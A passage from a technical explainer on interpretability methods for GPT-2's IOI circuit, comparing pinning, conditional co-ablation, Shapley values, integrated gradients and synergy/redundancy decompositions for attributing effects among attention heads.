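| Model | Ratio at $\alpha = 1$ | Ratio at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Ratio at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
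| product of two inputs | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| square of the sum | 1.49 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| chain | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For the product, removing a share $\alpha$ of either input alone lowers the output from 1 to $1-\alpha$, so the two separate effects sum to $2\alpha$. Removing the same share of both lowers it to $(1-\alpha)^2$, a joint effect of $2\alpha - \alpha^2$. The ratio of the sum to the joint effect is $2/(2-\alpha)$, which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks.

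Any smooth network is nearly linear over a small enough range, so curvature stops mattering when interventions are very weak. Components in a chain still carry the same signal, however, and summing their indirect effects counts it more than once. An excess that remains at very small intervention strengths therefore points to repeated counting.

Attribution patching can make this test possible with little compute, because it relies on the same slopes. One backward pass gives the slopes for all heads, and one run with a small joint change gives the figure to compare them with.

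The result applies only near the starting prompt. A saturated attention head may have almost no slope there, and a hard threshold has no effect until the change is large enough to cross it. The intermediate values may also never occur on real text.

In their published test on six IOI heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved only one head at a time. To learn whether the circuit's excess comes from a chain, they would also have to move all 26 heads together.

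### Pinning later heads in the IOI circuit

*Slaying the Hydra* turns pinning into a general method. It calls the pinned components "witnesses", a term from work on actual causality, the branch of philosophy that uses the Suzy and Billy example. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw makes a difference again.

The method begins with an ordinary run on the changed prompt, in which the researchers store the output of every head. They then reset a group of heads $M$ to baseline and pin a set $W$ of later heads to their stored outputs. Everything else recomputes. The effect is

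$$\text{Removal}(M; W) = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Nobody knows in advance which later heads will compensate, so the researchers draw many sets $W$ at random and average the results.

| Group of heads | Removal effect without pinning | Average removal effect with pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups seem about five times as important as the name movers without pinning, but the name movers have almost twice the effect of the backups once pinning is applied. Later heads therefore normally hide most of the damage from losing the name movers.

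The rise from 0.14 to 1.16 may combine compensation by the backups with compensation by the negative name mover, because the method can pin any later head. The rise therefore does not establish that the backups hold a second copy of the name movers' information. Pinning only the backups in one experiment and only the negative name movers in another could separate the two kinds of compensation.

The averages also depend on how many heads the researchers pin and how they choose them. Pinning creates an artificial state, because each pinned head keeps the output it computed from the residual stream as it was before the intervention.

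Pinning is of limited use for finding circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* includes a search method called JuntaLearner, which gives every head a score and uses the scores to draw sets of heads. It resets each set, measures the effect, and raises the scores of heads that appear in sets with large effects. In GPT-2 small, the sets shrink from 20 heads to one during the search. On all three models tested, starting with large sets gave better circuits than testing single heads throughout.

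The researchers judged the circuits by how much damage removing them does, how well they work alone, and how specific the damage is to one task. Pinning all eligible later heads made the circuits worse on all three criteria in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, pinning improved specificity but worsened the other two. The default settings for all three models pin nothing.

With those defaults, JuntaLearner scores an average of 0.65 out of 1 for removal damage across 15 combinations of model and task. Ranking heads by their separate removal effects scores 0.64. Separate effects can thus be a good guide to which heads matter even when their sum is a poor estimate of the joint effect.

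### Removing the name movers first

Conditional removal measures a component's effect twice, first with the other components intact and then with them removed. For two components, the difference between these effects is their interaction, so the test gives no information beyond an ordinary joint removal. In a larger set, it shows which components interact.

Gong and colleagues turned this comparison into a search for backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. The analyst first supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. The procedure for each other head $u$ is:

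1. Run the intact model and store its scores $z_\emptyset$ for every word in the vocabulary.
2. Set the output of $u$ to zero and measure how far the scores move.
3. Set all of $S$ to zero instead and store the new scores $z_S$.
4. Set $u$ to zero as well and measure how far the scores move from $z_S$.
5. Subtract the movement in step 2 from the movement in step 4.

The result is the growth in the head's effect:

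$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the score changes across words, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gave those words and averaged over prompts. Raising every score equally doesn't change the prediction, and it correctly gives a variance of zero. Steps 1 and 3 are the same for every head, so testing 141 candidates takes only 283 runs per prompt in addition to the intact run.

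Gong and colleagues tested whether this ranking recovers the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Conditional co-ablation reaches 0.941, while the best standard attribution method on the intact model reaches 0.665. Measuring effects only after the name movers are removed gives 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after the removal.

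Still, the intact model contains more information about the backups than 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers reaches 0.93 without removing anything. But this correlation finds heads that are active together and does not measure how their effects change.

A control experiment shows that the choice of primary set matters. The researchers sampled 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal causes. Removing these groups identified the backup heads with an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, which is worse than chance.

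The high ROC-AUC can also overstate the method's precision, since only four of the eight backups appear among its top eight heads. In tests on other groups of heads and another task, growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

The growth in a head's effect is closely related to the interactions that produce an excess. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the effect of $u$ equals the sum of all interactions between $u$ and members of $S$. Written for a single output such as the logit difference,

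$$\big[Y(S) - Y(S \cup \{u\})\big] - \big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{u\})\big] = \sum_{\emptyset \ne R \subseteq S} \mathrm{xINT}(R \cup \{u\})$$

Most of the useful information in this case comes from pairwise interactions. Adding up only those between the candidate and each name mover gives a ROC-AUC of 0.927, but takes 567 runs instead of 283.

Backups have positive interactions with the name movers, which produce a shortfall under removal. An excess would instead come from heads whose effects shrink after others are removed. Such heads tend to be at the bottom of the ranking, but the score can miss them because $\mathcal{E}$ ignores the sign of an effect. For example, the effect of the group of 118 heads outside the IOI circuit changes sign when the circuit is reset, a change of about 2.5, but its size shrinks only from 1.44 to 1.08. The signed difference is therefore better for explaining an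 excess.

### Shapley values

If components are removed one after another, their effects always sum to the joint effect, because each removal is measured from the state the previous one left. But each component's share depends on the order. In an AND gate, removing the first component produces the whole effect and removing the second adds nothing. Shapley values, introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, average each component's share over every possible order.

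Let $v(S) = Y(\emptyset) - Y(S)$ be the effect of removing the set $S$. With two components, the Shapley value of $A$ is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{A\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big]$$

In the OR gate, removing one component does nothing and removing both has an effect of 1, so $\phi_A = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12(1-0) = \tfrac12$. In the AND gate, removing either one has the full effect, so $\phi_A = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12$. A simple chain has the same removal effects as the AND gate, so $\phi_A$ is again $\tfrac12$. By symmetry, $B$ also gets $\tfrac12$ in all three cases.

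All three systems therefore receive the same answer, and it adds up to the total effect of 1. The excess has disappeared, and so has the evidence of what caused it. With more components, the general formula shows how this happens:

$$\phi_M = \sum_{T \ni M} \frac{\mathrm{xINT}(T)}{|T|}$$

where $\mathrm{xINT}(\{M\})$ is the component's own removal effect. Each interaction is split equally among its members, whatever its cause.

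In the measured IOI pair, for example, head 5 of layer 5 and head 6 of layer 8 have removal effects of 1.082 and 1.214, with an interaction of −0.503. Their Shapley values are 0.831 and 0.963, which sum to the joint effect of 1.793. A reader could not tell from the Shapley values alone that the heads interact.

Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for a whole model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing a billion subsets per second would take more than $10^{26}$ years for a single prompt pair. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, which would take about 19 hours to test at a thousand per second.

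Sampling random orders of the heads makes the calculation practical. One order of 144 heads takes 144 patched runs and gives each head a share of the joint effect. Averaging these shares over many orders approaches the exact values, and the shares sum to the joint effect even with a small sample of complete orders.

Some averages over sets lack this property. *Slaying the Hydra* describes a sampler that compares sets containing a head with sets of the same size that lack it. This stops heads from getting credit just for appearing in large sets. But a set without the head contains one more of the other heads, so a head that does nothing can get a nonzero score. The researchers use the scores only for ranking.

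### Integrated gradients and explicit interactions

Integrated gradients spread an effect over components by following a path from one set of values to another. Each component gets its own change multiplied by the average slope of the output along the path:

$$\text{IG}_M = \Delta_M \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial M}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For a smooth AND gate, $f = st$, the slope with respect to $s$ is $t$. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, this slope averages $\tfrac12$. For a smooth OR gate, $f = s + t - st$, the slope is $1 - t$, which also averages $\tfrac12$. Integrated gradients therefore give both gates the same attributions, as Shapley values do.

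For a chain, the result depends on whether the calculation recomputes $B$ when $A$ changes. If it does, each receives 1 and the sum is 2. If it instead treats $A$ and $B$ as separate inputs, $A$ receives 0 and $B$ receives 1, so the values sum to the total effect but leave out $A$'s effect through $B$.

Gong and colleagues used a version that changes all the heads of one layer along the path while later layers recompute. The shares then add up within each layer but not across layers. Even within a layer, they add up only approximately, because the researchers replace the integral with five steps. The method was less reliable for finding the backups than removing one head at a time (ROC-AUC of 0.581 versus 0.603).

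Listing the interactions separately keeps the information that both methods average away. For the 26 IOI heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula gives

$$4.75 = 3.51 + 2.15 - 0.91$$

The first term, 3.51, is the sum of the heads' insertion effects. The second is the sum of each head's interaction with everything that bypasses it. The last is the net interaction from removing the heads together. The positive 2.15 measures how much the heads depend on the rest of the changed prompt, which neither the joint effect nor a set of Shapley values would capture.

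This approach is feasible for pairs. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so measuring them all on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 10 million runs. But the resulting list still would not be enough to identify the cause, since an AND gate and a chain produce the same list.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic effects

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) divides influence by type instead of assigning it all to single components. Influence is redundant if setting either of two variables can produce it, unique if only one of them can, and synergistic if both must be set.

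Let $\pi(A)$ be the largest difference in average output that an experimenter can produce by setting $A$, and $\pi(A,B)$ the largest that setting both can produce. With two variables, the parts are

$$R = \min\big(\pi(A), \pi(B)\big), \qquad U_A = \pi(A) - R, \qquad U_B = \pi(B) - R$$

$$S = \pi(A,B) - \pi(A) - \pi(B) + R$$

$R$ is the redundant part, $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the unique parts, and $S$ is the synergistic part. They are never negative and always sum to $\pi(A,B)$. Rearranging the last equation gives

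$$\pi(A) + \pi(B) - \pi(A,B) = R - S$$

An excess in these quantities therefore means there is more redundancy than synergy. Like a negative interaction, this restates the excess without explaining it.

The labels also depend on the state of the other component. Jansma calculates the split for logic gates whose inputs are 1 with probability $p$. An OR gate has a redundant part of $1-p$ and a synergistic part of $p$, and an AND gate has the reverse. At $p = \tfrac12$ the two gates have identical splits. Setting $p = 0$ puts the other component at its baseline value, as in an insertion experiment, and $p = 1$ puts it at its changed value, as in a removal experiment. The same formulas give the splits for a chain and for a simple sum:

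| System | Other component at baseline | Other component at changed value |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | redundant 1 | synergistic 1 |
| AND gate | synergistic 1 | redundant 1 |
| Chain | redundant 1 | redundant 1 |
| $Y = A + B$ | redundant 1, synergistic 1 | redundant 1, synergistic 1 |

The split separates the OR gate, the AND gate and the chain when it is calculated in both states. But "redundant" here means only that either component is enough to control the output. A chain therefore counts as redundant even though it contains no duplicate, and an AND gate counts as redundant under removal even though both of its inputs are necessary.

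The last row shows a weakness of defining redundancy as a minimum. $A$ and $B$ add independently, yet the split assigns one unit to redundancy and one to synergy. Jansma acknowledges that critics consider this kind of definition too simple and that other definitions are possible.

Because $\pi$ always takes the largest possible difference, the split can also miss effects that oppose each other. Resetting the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, resetting the outside heads lowers it by 1.44, and resetting both lowers it by 3.68. The largest of these differences comes from resetting only the circuit, so the parts sum to 4.75 instead of the joint effect of 3.68. This total consists of 1.44 that is redundant and 3.31 that is unique to the circuit. The split therefore implies an excess of 1.44, but the actual excess is about 2.5.

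Jansma tried the method, with words as the variables, on a language model that rates how positive a text is. He added words to 25 openings such as "this movie is". In "horribly bad", the influence was mostly redundant because both words are negative. In "not bad", it had a strong synergistic part, and in "really bad", it was mostly unique to "bad". These results match the words' meanings, but they do not show how well the method would work for attention heads or neurons.

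The number of parts grows even faster than the number of subsets. Two variables have 4 parts, three have 18 and four have 166. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables, which rules out a split over 26 separate heads, but a researcher could use a few groups of heads instead, such as the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and the negative name movers.
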